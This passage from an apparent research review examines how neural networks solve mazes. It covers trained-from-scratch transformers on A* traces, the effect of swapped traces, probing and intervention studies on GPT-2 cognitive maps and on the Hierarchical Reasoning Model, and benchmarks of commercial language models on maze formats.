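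The test set contains 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search produce mazes without loops. Kruskal's removes walls in random order and tends to leave short dead ends. The "drunkard's walk" carves open chambers and looping passages. The fifth generator blocks cells at random, as Lehnert and colleagues did for Searchformer.

### A checker for search traces

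The checker is a program that carries out the trace one line at a time, keeping its own frontier and closed set. It flags the first line that breaks a rule. The 3×3 maze from the previous section has its start at (0,2), its goal at (1,0) and walls at (1,2) and (2,0). These invented mistakes show what the program looks for:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Malformed line | "create 0 c2 c1", with a coordinate missing |
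| Entering a wall | "create 1 2" after closing (0,2) |
| Not a neighbour | "create 1 1" after closing (0,2), which is diagonal to it |
| Already closed | "create 0 2" after closing (0,1) |
| Not on the frontier | "close 2 1" before any line has created (2,1) |
| Not the lowest sum | closing (2,1), with g + h = 5, while (1,0) has 3 |
| Goal not reached | the trace ends before "close 1 0" |
| Plan doesn't match | the trace reaches the goal from (0,0), but the plan goes through (1,1) |

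The last of these appears only in the 2026 version. In this example, the plan is a valid shortest path, but it differs from the path found in the trace.

One wrong line fails a trace of any length, but the check is otherwise fairly lenient. Neither version lists omitting an open neighbour as an error, and the 2026 breakdown of errors has no category for closing a cell that doesn't have the lowest sum. A valid trace is therefore a series of legal steps, but not necessarily the exact log that A* would produce.

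The team checks the plan separately and counts it as correct if every move goes to a neighbouring open cell and the last move reaches the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The team compared three kinds of training data. One had only mazes and plans, and another also had the correct A* trace for each maze. For the third, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the trace of an unrelated maze, usually with a different start and goal. The plan was still the right one for the maze in the prompt. These are the results on new Wilson mazes, in percent:

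| Training data | Plan accuracy | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 10.0 | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 0 |

The model trained on swapped traces learned to write a search of some other maze and then solve the one it was given. Its traces usually fail because they start from the wrong cell, so the first cell they close isn't on the frontier. Others fail because they run into a wall in the given maze.

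The 3.4-point advantage over correct traces is too small to mean much, because some scores moved by almost nine points when the team repeated a similar experiment from different random starting weights. The gap between either kind of trace and no trace is large.

### Unfamiliar mazes

Swapped traces have a clearer advantage on mazes from other generators. The table combines two sets of models, one trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes for the 2025 version of the study and the other on 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes. "Valid" is again the percentage of correct plans that follow a valid trace.

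| Test mazes | Wilson: correct traces | Valid | Wilson: swapped | Searchformer-style: correct traces | Valid | Searchformer-style: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 50.1 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 40.8 | 89.0 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 49.7 | 96.2 | 51.9 | 44.6 | 93.0 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 30.8 | 82.1 | 41.7 | 19.9 | 85.4 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 2.5 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 62.1 | 85.2 | 95.4 |
| Searchformer-style | 0 | – | 0.2 | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 |

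Models trained on swapped traces do better in every row. For the Searchformer-style models, this result also held with new starting weights, and a different shuffle of the traces changed the swapped model's accuracy by at most about three points. But neither kind of trace gave the Wilson models a general method for finding paths, since models trained on either kind failed almost completely on Searchformer-style mazes. Accuracy also reportedly dropped on longer problems.

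The advantage may arise because a model trained on correct traces learns to depend on them, while a model trained on swapped traces learns to ignore the wall information in them. Errors in the trace on an unfamiliar maze would then cause errors in only the first model's plan. If this explanation is right, the first model's failures on unfamiliar mazes are evidence that it uses its trace.

### How loose is the connection?

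Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace isn't a reliable sign of a correct plan. They found many correct plans after invalid traces in their own models and in those of Lehnert and colleagues, at every size from 15 to 175 million parameters.

Their published figures suggest a closer connection than this. For the Searchformer-style model with correct traces, averages over the five test sets allow a rough calculation:

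- The plan is correct for 44.7% of mazes.
- The plan is correct and the trace is valid for 38.7%.
- The trace breaks no rule of A* for 46.4%, including cases where the plan doesn't match it.

The plan is correct at least 83% of the time when the trace follows the rules, and at most 11% of the time when the trace breaks one. A valid trace is therefore quite a good predictor of a correct plan for this model. This doesn't show that the trace produces the plan, because an unfamiliar maze could cause errors in both independently.

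The check is also strict, since one wrong line makes the whole trace invalid. If a trace has 500 lines and errors are independent, 97.7% validity corresponds to about one wrong line in 21,000, and even the 81.1% in the table corresponds to one in 2,400. A trace that fails may therefore record the search accurately apart from one error, and a model could recover from that error and still use the rest.

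Across all five test sets, the main Wilson model with correct traces writes a malformed line in 35.8% of its responses. Another 10.2% first go wrong by closing a cell that isn't on the frontier, and only 3.0% by entering a wall. The model seems to make more mistakes in keeping track of the search than in reading the maze. The clearest cases of the model writing one thing and doing another are the 8.2% of responses in which the trace is legal but the plan doesn't match it.

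### Mixed traces and reinforcement learning

Accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, high when all the traces are correct or all are swapped and lower when the two are mixed, which suggests that the content of the traces makes some difference. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data is what helps a model, whatever the pattern means.

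A more specific explanation that also fits the dip is that a model trained on a mixture has to learn two methods, each from only part of the data, and determine which kind of trace it has just written. A model trained on correct traces can learn to read the route from the trace, while one trained on swapped traces has to find the route some other way. If this is right, the content of the traces matters because it determines which method the model learns.

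The team then trained the models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each maze, the model writes 16 answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward depends only on the plan, so a nonsensical trace doesn't lower it. The table gives percentages on Wilson mazes for models that first trained on 50,000 mazes with mixed traces. These models trained for longer than the 2025 ones, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table.

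| Swapped traces in training | Plan accuracy before | Plan accuracy after | Validity before | Validity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| 50% | 61.8 | 87.9 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| 75% | 60.0 | 91.2 | 30.3 | 13.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in all three models, and raised it most in the one with the fewest valid traces. The share of valid traces rose in one model and fell in the other two. One would expect this if each model had learned two methods and the reward strengthened whichever worked better, but nobody has tested that explanation.

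After reinforcement learning, the share of error-free responses over the five test sets rose from 42.6% to 47.8% for the Wilson model trained only on correct traces, but fell from 39.7% to 32.8% for the Searchformer-style model trained the same way. The Searchformer-style model wrote fewer malformed lines than before, but the number of traces in which its first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the frontier more than doubled.

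### Do harder mazes get longer traces?

People often take the length of a model's written reasoning as a measure of its effort. Palod, Stechly and colleagues tested this in *Performative Thinking?* (2025) on a model trained with correct traces for 500,000 Wilson mazes. They defined a maze's difficulty as the number of operations A* needs to solve it, which is proportional to the length of the A* trace.

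On new Wilson mazes, *Beyond Semantics* reports an ordinary correlation of only 0.40 between the length of the model's trace and the maze's difficulty, but a rank correlation of 0.98. Rank correlation compares only the order of the mazes, so harder mazes almost always get longer traces. A few extremely long traces could account for the lower figure, since the model sometimes keeps writing until it reaches its limit of 32,000 tokens. Length is very strongly related to difficulty on familiar mazes, but not on sufficiently unfamiliar ones such as Searchformer-style mazes, where the correlation was 0.02.

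Palod and colleagues also gave the model 100 grids with no walls. It solved five, and its traces were often extremely long. However, an open grid is an odd test of search effort, because every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal has the same g + h, so the amount of work A* does depends on how it breaks ties. The prompt is also unlike any in training because it lists no walls. Dualformer failed in much the same way on mazes with few walls.

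Both papers conclude that trace length depends on how similar a maze is to the training data rather than on how much computation the maze requires. The Wilson result suggests the narrower conclusion that the model learned to imitate A*, including the length of its search, on one kind of maze, and that this imitation fails on other kinds.

### Where is the maze when the trace describes another one?

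When the model is trained on swapped traces, each trace is unrelated to the maze in the prompt, so training doesn't teach the model to put information about that maze into the trace. Yet the trained model solves 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, in which only one route avoids all the walls and dead ends. It must therefore take the walls from the prompt and work out the connections and the route in its activations. The study doesn't pursue this implication, which is inferred from the model's behaviour rather than found by examining its activations.

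A model that writes swapped traces would be good to study because it can't copy the frontier or the route from the trace. When the trace is correct, a researcher who finds either one in the activations can't easily tell whether the model computed it or copied it from the text.

If the inference holds, the model can't use a trace about another maze to carry intermediate results forward. The trace gives it thousands of extra positions where it can compute in parallel, but not a longer chain of dependent steps. Any search of the real maze before the first move therefore has to fit into the model's layers, as in Stan and jirpy.

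One plausible reason swapped traces help so much is that they give the model extra positions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of written reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the dots helped on a task the model can split into parallel parts, but didn't seem to replace reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

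The traces may instead help mainly during training. A swapped trace still shows which cells are neighbours and how far apart cells are, thousands of times more often than a plan alone. Dualformer gained a lot from traces in training even when it wrote none in the test. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the swapped model write the plan without a trace. If its accuracy did not fall, the benefit would have come from training.

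With the gap-filling method of Nolte and colleagues, a model solved most mazes of this size without a trace, so the 10.0% for plans alone doesn't prove that a model needs one. Both kinds of trace seem to make up for a weakness of ordinary next-token training.

### Does a model use its own correct trace?

The swapping experiment shows that a model can learn to solve mazes without a meaningful trace. It doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them, because the researchers changed the training data and trained a new model. Quanta Magazine describes the study as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones, which could suggest that the researchers edited what a finished model had written.

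Changing a trained model's trace would be a more direct test. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) does this with a model that looks at a scene, writes out its reasoning and then chooses how to move. Replacing only the written reasoning, while keeping the image, instructions and weights the same, made the model's decisions worse, so that model does use what it writes.

The same kind of test could work for mazes if researchers edited a correct trace so that the search reaches the goal through a cell that is really a wall. The model would be following the trace if it then wrote a plan through the wall, and relying on the prompt or on something already in its activations if it wrote the correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report a test like this, so the 97.7% validity fits either explanation.

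### Beyond mazes trained from scratch

To see whether the results extend to language models, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in structured English. The figures are plan accuracies in percent:

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
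| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Training on swapped traces greatly improves on the original model, but training on plans alone does as well or better on four of the five maze types, so the irrelevant traces seem to contribute nothing. Correct traces help on depth-first mazes, where every correct plan followed a valid trace. These results fit the common-sense view of traces better than the results from models trained from scratch do. The team suggests that Qwen may have seen similar problems before and only needed to learn the answer format.

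Experiments on grade-school arithmetic gave similar results. Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze study, trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems whose steps a program can check. Models trained on swapped traces answered nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15. On the 15-operation problems, a model that wrote no trace answered 25% correctly, and one trained on correct traces answered 99%.

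They suggest that mazes differ from arithmetic because the unfamiliar mazes have a different structure but fit on the same grid, whereas a harder arithmetic problem needs more steps in sequence. When the model can't complete those steps in one pass through its layers, it needs a trace that carries real intermediate results. This explanation agrees with the limit on swapped traces described above, and predicts that swapped traces should stop working on mazes that require a long enough chain of dependent steps.

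Training on correct traces doesn't guarantee that a model writes valid ones here either. Training covered problems with up to 15 operations. On problems with 23, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these traces looked correct in form and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. But Puduppully and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than the maze study does, pointing out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

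### Should anyone read traces as thought?

Kambhampati and colleagues cite the maze results in arguing that the text a language model writes before its answer shouldn't be called "reasoning" or "thinking", because those words imply that the text explains the answer. The text may resemble human reasoning simply because the training data does. In one of their group's experiments, people who saw this text were more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. They recommend checking the answer itself, and advise against relying on the text to monitor AI systems where safety is critical.

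They claim only that traces need not have a meaning that people can read. The swapped traces support this well, but Dualformer, which they also cite, is weaker support. They argue that deleting steps from A* logs destroys the logs' meaning, but a shortened log still contains true information about the maze being solved.

In place of reasoning, they tentatively suggest that a trace is a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA that makes a correct solution more likely:

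P(correct | T + PA) > P(correct | T)

Training would then teach the model to produce a helpful addition to the prompt (a PA) for each task. This explanation is compatible with almost any result, since a correct search log would also be a helpful PA. It also doesn't explain much about the swapped model, whose traces aren't tailored to the maze. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati describes the underlying process as "approximate retrieval" from training data, closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with a model that solves most new Wilson mazes, each of which has only one route, unless retrieval includes computing a route from the walls in the prompt.

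Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the maze study. In the same Quanta Magazine essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed critical papers from the summer of 2025, but he objected specifically to Apple's work on models that are now obsolete. That objection doesn't apply to the maze results, which come from models the researchers trained themselves.

*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position: it agrees that written reasoning isn't an explanation, but treats the tokens as working state that the model writes in one step and uses in the next. People may interpret the words differently from how the model uses them. This is a reasonable hypothesis for a model trained on correct traces, and the costs and coordinates in the log would be obvious candidates for that state. The swapped model has to keep its working state for the maze somewhere else, most likely in its activations.

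## Do other training data and designs produce the same map?

Stan, Terry and jirpy all learned from mazes written as shuffled lists of connections, along with the correct paths through them. With other training data or a different kind of network, the internal map might look different or never form. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues tested the effect of training data in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) by comparing a transformer trained on aimless walks with two trained on shortest paths.

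### Learning a grid by wandering

They used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language-model design with 124 million parameters, on 4×4 grids without any walls. Every sequence gives the 16 cells new random two-letter names and describes a walk by alternating names and compass directions. A short walk might look like this:

```
ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH ab
```

The walk goes around a block of four cells and ends where it began. A model that keeps track of position can predict the final "ab", even though "gh" and "ab" have not appeared next to each other earlier in the text.

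This task is almost the reverse of Stan's, in which (1,2) is always the same place and the passages change. Here the layout never changes, and the model has to learn which name belongs to which place. With no walls, two cells are connected whenever they are neighbours, so their coordinates give a complete map, whereas in a maze the coordinates don't show where the walls are. The directions also give the geometry explicitly, unlike an adjacency list.

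The team trained each model on a million grids:

| Model | What it reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | a random walk of 120 steps | every next direction and cell |
| SP-Hamiltonian | a walk that visits each cell exactly once | a shortest path between two given cells |
| SP-Random Walk | a random walk of 10 to 50 steps | a shortest path between two given cells |

The SP-Random Walk model started as a copy of the SP-Hamiltonian model and was then trained further on random walks, so it isn't an independent third case.

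The foraging model predicted a legal next step 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids, which are larger than any in its training. The SP-Hamiltonian model solved every problem of the kind it trained on, but only 3.6% of those that required a straight path across a 5×5 grid. The SP-Random Walk model solved 78% of these straight-path problems and 42.2% of 5×5 problems overall. The foraging model's score isn't comparable with the other two models' scores, because a legal next step is much easier to find than a whole shortest path.

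On its own 4×4 grids, the foraging model was right every time after two or three steps of a walk, 71% of the time after about 11, and over 96% of the time after 30. Early in a walk, it is slightly biased towards turning back, which is always legal and leads to a cell whose name has already appeared. A new cell has a random name that the model can't predict. Baumgartner and colleagues think the model stops using this simple rule as it builds a map. Even at its strongest, the bias makes a reversal only about 12% more likely than the average alternative, but that is enough to decide the answer if the model always picks its most likely move.

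### When the model stops needing directions

The team looked for the map by training linear probes to predict each cell's coordinates from its activation vector. The probes' R², the share of the variation they explain, rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. If all cells are equally common, an R² of 0.93 corresponds to a typical error of 0.3 of a cell in each direction, which is usually small enough to identify the right cell.

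Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the probe's directions for the two coordinates are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, and they take this as a sign of a true Cartesian coordinate system. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space are typically about as close to perpendicular.

They then tested at which layer the model no longer needs the earlier directions. At the input to one layer, they set the vectors of all earlier direction tokens to zero, keeping the cell names and the last direction, and had the model complete a loop like the one above. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards. By layer 8, the model must have moved the information it uses from the direction tokens to other positions.

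For loops of two steps, however, which only go out and back, accuracy was already 65% with the deletion at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2. Several attention heads in layer 1 attend from a direction token to the cell before last, which is all this case requires.

In another experiment, the team copied layer 1's attention output at the final direction token from one walk into another that ended with a different direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model then predicted the cell in the copied direction from the second walk's current position. At this stage, the output evidently encodes a move such as "go east" more than a particular destination.

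The two models trained on shortest paths, by contrast, depended on direction tokens throughout the network. When the team deleted these tokens, accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep computing positions from the recorded moves instead of using a finished map. Extra training on random walks helped with larger grids but did not remove the models' dependence on direction tokens.

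The deletion results are good evidence that the foraging model finishes an important part of its computation by layer 8. The coordinates become most readable at the same layer, so they are a plausible candidate for its result. Showing that the model uses them would require editing the coordinates directly, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position in their model of Manhattan.

The contrast between the models is less certain, because the tests were different. The foraging model only had to name the last cell of a loop, while the others had to write a complete path. If short paths stopped depending on the directions at layer 4 and long ones at layer 10, the average over all paths would rise gradually even though each kind had a sharp jump. The team also reports coordinate probes only for the foraging model. The evidence against a similar map in the other two comes from two-dimensional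 plots. In the plot for the SP-Hamiltonian model, for example, mirror-image cells have almost the same position.

### Does training on paths prevent a map?

The results for jirpy suggest that a readable map doesn't depend on learning to predict the adjacency list. Jirpy was trained only on paths and has a readable map, while hallway, which also learned to predict the adjacency list, does not.

The amount of feedback may matter more. The foraging model learns from every step of a 120-step walk, but the other two learn only from the path, which averages four cells on a 4×4 grid. The comparison therefore changes both the kind of data and the number of useful predictions per grid. Models trained on A* logs also received more feedback than models trained only on solutions. Training a shortest-path model to predict both its input walk and the path would separate the two effects.

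Variety in the training data may matter too. The SP-Hamiltonian model trained only on walks of exactly 16 cells, and it solved none of the walks of other lengths that the team tested. A model can do well on such uniform data with a method that only works for that format. Such a method would have worked less well for Jirpy, which trained on mazes of different sizes and densities.

### A network that sees the whole grid

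The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 2025, is the best studied of the recursive networks that receive the maze as a grid. It has 27 million parameters and represents a 30×30 maze as 900 tokens, each marking one cell as blocked, free, the start or the goal. Every token can attend to every other, unlike in Stan.

HRM keeps two vectors of 512 numbers for each cell, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H, and updates them in turn:

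z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the embedded maze, and f_L and f_H are separate transformers with four layers each. The model makes two low-level updates and then one high-level update, and goes through this sequence twice per round. One round amounts to 24 layers, and the maximum of 16 rounds to 384, compared with six in Stan. The model produces its answer, a grid with the path marked, from z_H.

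Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined the released version of HRM on Maze-Hard. The share of answers with a valid path was 24.7% after the first round and 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%, so HRM finds most of its routes by the second round. On hard Sudoku puzzles, by contrast, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* reports that HRM often makes no progress for many rounds and then suddenly finds the answer.

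### What can be read from HRM's states

Linear probes identified walls and free cells with 100% accuracy from the first round onwards. This is almost no evidence of an internal map, because the input labels every wall and HRM receives that input again at every low-level update.

A better target for probes is whether a cell lies on the shortest route, because HRM has to compute this. Probes predicted it from the high-level state with 98.2% accuracy after the first round and 98.8% after the last. But most cells aren't on the route, so a probe that always answered "no" would also score well, and Rodrigues and Kang don't report that baseline.

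The baseline can be calculated for some other targets. One probe predicts whether the model's current answer contains a valid path, and its accuracy on the high-level state rises from 84.6% to 95.7% over the 16 rounds. But about 75% of answers are invalid after the first round and about 92% are valid at the end, so guessing the more common outcome every time would achieve those same percentages. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from the change in how many of HRM's answers are valid. The corresponding probe on the low-level state ends at 92.1%, no better than guessing. These probes also predict the quality of HRM's answer rather than the layout of the maze.

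Each cell's distance to the goal would be more interesting to find, since it depends on the whole maze and would help in choosing a route. The study trained probes for this distance but marks their scores as unreliable.

### Removing what the probes found

Rodrigues and Kang next removed each probe's direction from HRM's states and, for comparison, removed random directions. Removing the probe directions had little effect, and no more than removing random ones. The directions from which a property could be decoded were therefore a poor guide to the directions HRM depends on.

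HRM must use the walls in some form, because it couldn't otherwise find valid routes. The removals may have done so little partly because the same information lies along many directions. Training the dead-end probe with different random seeds gave almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.02. The wall and route probes were more consistent, with averages of 0.79 and 0.77. HRM can also recover wall information from the input at the next low-level update. The experiment shows that HRM doesn't depend on these single directions, but not that it ignores what they represent.

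The researchers also tested features found with sparse autoencoders. Deleting the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 percentage points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.35. They conclude that HRM spreads its computation widely, with no small set of especially important features.

The tie may simply reflect damage from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. The edited states passed through the autoencoder, but the researchers compared the results with the original model, not with an unedited reconstruction, so any such damage would appear in both conditions. In the dictionary of 2,048 features whose activity they describe, 1,799 were active less than 0.1% of the time, so a random set of 50 would contain only about six that were active more often. Deleting the rarely active ones should do almost nothing. In a separate experiment on Sudoku with a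 retrained HRM, deleting the top 50 features lowered accuracy by 29.64 points and deleting a random 50 lowered it by 29.63. It would be surprising if two different sets of features mattered so equally.

The edits to Stan and Terry could succeed where these failed because Spies and colleagues chose features that represented a known connection and tested whether changing them altered the path as expected. Rodrigues and Kang chose features by how strongly they activated and looked only for damage. A closer equivalent would be to change the features for one wall in HRM and check whether the route then goes through it.

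Swapping whole states had much larger effects. In round 5 or later, replacing the low-level state z_L with one from a different maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state z_H had little effect until the last round, when it lowered the share by 26 points. The researchers infer that the low-level state holds the route as it develops and the high-level state produces the final answer.

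But setting z_L to zero in a single round never lowered the score by more than 4.5 points, and doing so in every round lowered it by only 8.5. HRM can apparently rebuild a missing low-level state from the maze and z_H, but has trouble when the state describes another maze. The swaps show that z_L holds something specific to the maze. This could be the route or a working copy of the walls that conflicts with the input after a swap.

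### Where each update looks

HRM's name suggests that the high-level network plans the whole route while the low-level one handles local detail. *One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) tested whether such a division can arise when both updates use the same network. Its model has a single four-layer transformer, and the only built-in difference between the updates is that low-level updates receive the maze and high-level updates don't. It solves 71.0% of Maze-Hard exactly, compared with 74.5% for HRM, which has twice as many parameters.

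When the researchers decoded the two states partway through, the high-level state always gave a complete answer, though sometimes a wrong one. The low-level state left some cells undecided, and which cells these were changed from one update to the next. This difference nearly vanished in models that received the maze at both kinds of update. However, training scores only the high-level state, so it directly pushes that state, but not the low-level one, to resemble an answer.

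Attention is also more concentrated on nearby cells in low-level updates than in high-level ones, in every layer. The gap is largest in the last layer, where about 15 percentage points more of a typical path cell's attention goes to the four cells around it in a low-level update. For the surrounding 5×5 window, the difference is about 31 points.

To see whether this matters for solving mazes, Shen and colleagues changed the attention in five finished models without retraining them. These are the averages in percent:

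| Change to attention | Mazes solved exactly | Cells correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 99.0 |
| Low-level: spread evenly over everything | 0.1 | 87.9 |
| Low-level: 5×5 window blocked | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| Low-level: only the 5×5 window | 1.6 | 93.8 |
| Low-level: only random cells, same number | 0.0 | 84.6 |
| High-level: spread evenly over everything | 67.3 | 98.9 |
| High-level: 5×5 window blocked | 68.5 | 98.9 |
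| High-level: only the 5×5 window | 55.4 | 98.6 |

Low-level updates need the nearby cells, and random cells are a poor substitute. But nearby cells aren't enough, because the models solve only 1.6% of mazes when low-level attention is limited to the window. Information could still cross two cells per layer, and each round's low-level updates contain 16 layers, so it could cover even a long route within a few rounds. So the models presumably fail because they learned to use distant cells directly and can't switch to another method during the test.

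High-level updates seem to matter less, but the experiment tested them less fully. Each round has four low-level updates and two high-level ones. The researchers changed all four low-level updates but left the last high-level one unchanged because it produces the answer. The drop to 55.4% suggests that high-level updates make some use of distant cells, though results varied widely across the five models (standard deviation 14 points).

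The window is also defined without regard to walls, so these measurements, unlike the analysis of hallway's adjacency head, don't distinguish an open neighbour from a blocked one. They show that low-level updates attend to nearby cells, but not whether they follow the passages.

*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* seems to find the opposite division of labour. It adds noise to one cell's state and measures how much of the resulting change stays within one step along the path. In the Tiny Recursive Model, a relative of HRM that also shares one network between both updates, 58% of the change stayed within one step when the noise was in the high-level state. Only 3.2% did when it was in the low-level state, barely above the 2.6% expected by chance. The high-level effect did spread from one cycle to the next, with only 3.9% staying within one step.

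One study measures attention, which shows where an update gets its information. The other measures how noise spreads, which shows how far a single cell's influence reaches. An update can draw on distant cells and still pass on little from any one of them. If a high-level update spread its attention evenly over 900 cells, each would receive about 0.1%, so noise in one cell would hardly affect the others and most of the change would stay in that cell. This doesn't explain why low-level noise spreads so evenly, which may reflect a difference between the two models. Measuring both attention and noise in the same network would settle whether the results differ because of the models or the measurements.

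### Language models and two ways to write a maze

General language models have learned from enormous amounts of text, and few of their training examples are likely to look like a list of maze connections. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, from April 2026, tests four of them on mazes from the maze-dataset library. The researchers wrote each maze either as an adjacency list or as a grid of characters with "#" for walls and "." for open cells. They asked for the path directly or told the model to reason step by step first. There were 50 mazes of each size, with the start and goal in opposite corners. The table shows the percentage of correct paths without worked examples in the prompt:

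| Model | 5×5 list, direct | 5×5 grid, direct | 5×5 list, step by step | 5×5 grid, step by step | 9×9 list, step by step | 9×9 grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8 | 34 | 86 | 34 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 26 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 16 | 74 | 30 | 24 | 10 |

With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini solved 86% of 5×5 mazes written as lists but only 34% of those written as character grids. The researchers conclude that language models don't build robust spatial world models, since a robust world model should work with any format. But Gemini did better on grids when it had to answer directly, solving 34% of them and 8% of the lists. For GPT-5-mini, the format made almost no difference with either prompt.

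Scores like these can't show how a model represents the maze internally. A model that reasons in text can search the list for the current cell, write down its neighbours, and continue from there. Gemini wrote out a breadth-first search this way when answering the study's questions about distances. Its record of the maze could be mostly in the text, as with the models trained on A* logs, so a high score would not require a complete map in the activations.

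A low score is equally ambiguous. A model has to count a character grid's rows and columns correctly to tell which cells are next to each other. If it miscounts, it will fail even if it would build a good map from correct information. The grids may also have lowered scores. In maze-dataset's mazes, walls stand between cells, so a drawing needs extra characters for them, and positions in the drawing may not match the coordinates in the expected answer. The paper's sample grid has no route to its goal because both cells next to the goal are walls, though that grid may be only an illustration.

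The scoring was also strict, since only the stored path counted as correct even though percolation probably left some mazes with several shortest paths. But the same rule applied to the lists, so it can't explain why Gemini's scores differed between the formats.

The study tests for lasting knowledge of the maze by asking four questions about distances, the last of which repeats the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini mostly worked out the answer again, which the researchers interpret as a failure to build on earlier results. Claude-Haiku-4.5, however, often referred back to its previous analysis. A model that has a map could also repeat the calculation, since the instructions ask for an explanation every time. The figures of 96 to 99% that the paper presents as semantic understanding measure only how similar two explanations are in meaning, and similar explanations can both be wrong.

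The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently. They recommend probes and activation analysis as a next step. They also credit Nolte and colleagues with finding the readable maze map and the adjacency heads, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues reported these findings in their 2023 paper.

The scores are also a poor guide to what language models can do, because Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5 are smaller, cheaper versions and stronger models were available when the study appeared. A stronger model might solve both formats perfectly, but its score wouldn't show whether it used an internal map or a long written search.

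### Giving the network a grid to write on

Some newer tests hide the maze, so a model must work out the layout from the results of its moves. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (Potapov, 2026) describes an earlier study in which language models did not reliably match human performance on even small mazes of this kind. The models did better when they wrote down coordinates and the objects they had found, but these notes were often incomplete or inconsistent.

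Potapov then asks whether a small network does better with a memory laid out as a grid. The networks learn from scratch on boards of up to 4×5 cells, some with keys to collect or rivers that carry the player along. In one task, the network sees the starting map and up to eight moves, and must predict the final position without being given the positions in between. A transformer that reads the map as plain text can learn the simplest moves, but it becomes less accurate as the boards grow and the sequences of moves get longer. A network with a grid memory, which it fills from the map and updates after each move, predicts every test example correctly on some tasks where the text model doesn't.

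Extra memory without a grid structure didn't consistently help on new mazes, even when the network fitted its training data perfectly. This suggests that the memory's structure matters more than its size, although the networks had different numbers of parameters. The grid memory's design also places neighbouring cells side by side from the start, a layout that Stan and Terry had to learn. Potapov's comparison measures only predictions, so it doesn't show whether the text model builds a poor map, or builds a good one and loses track of its position as the moves accumulate.
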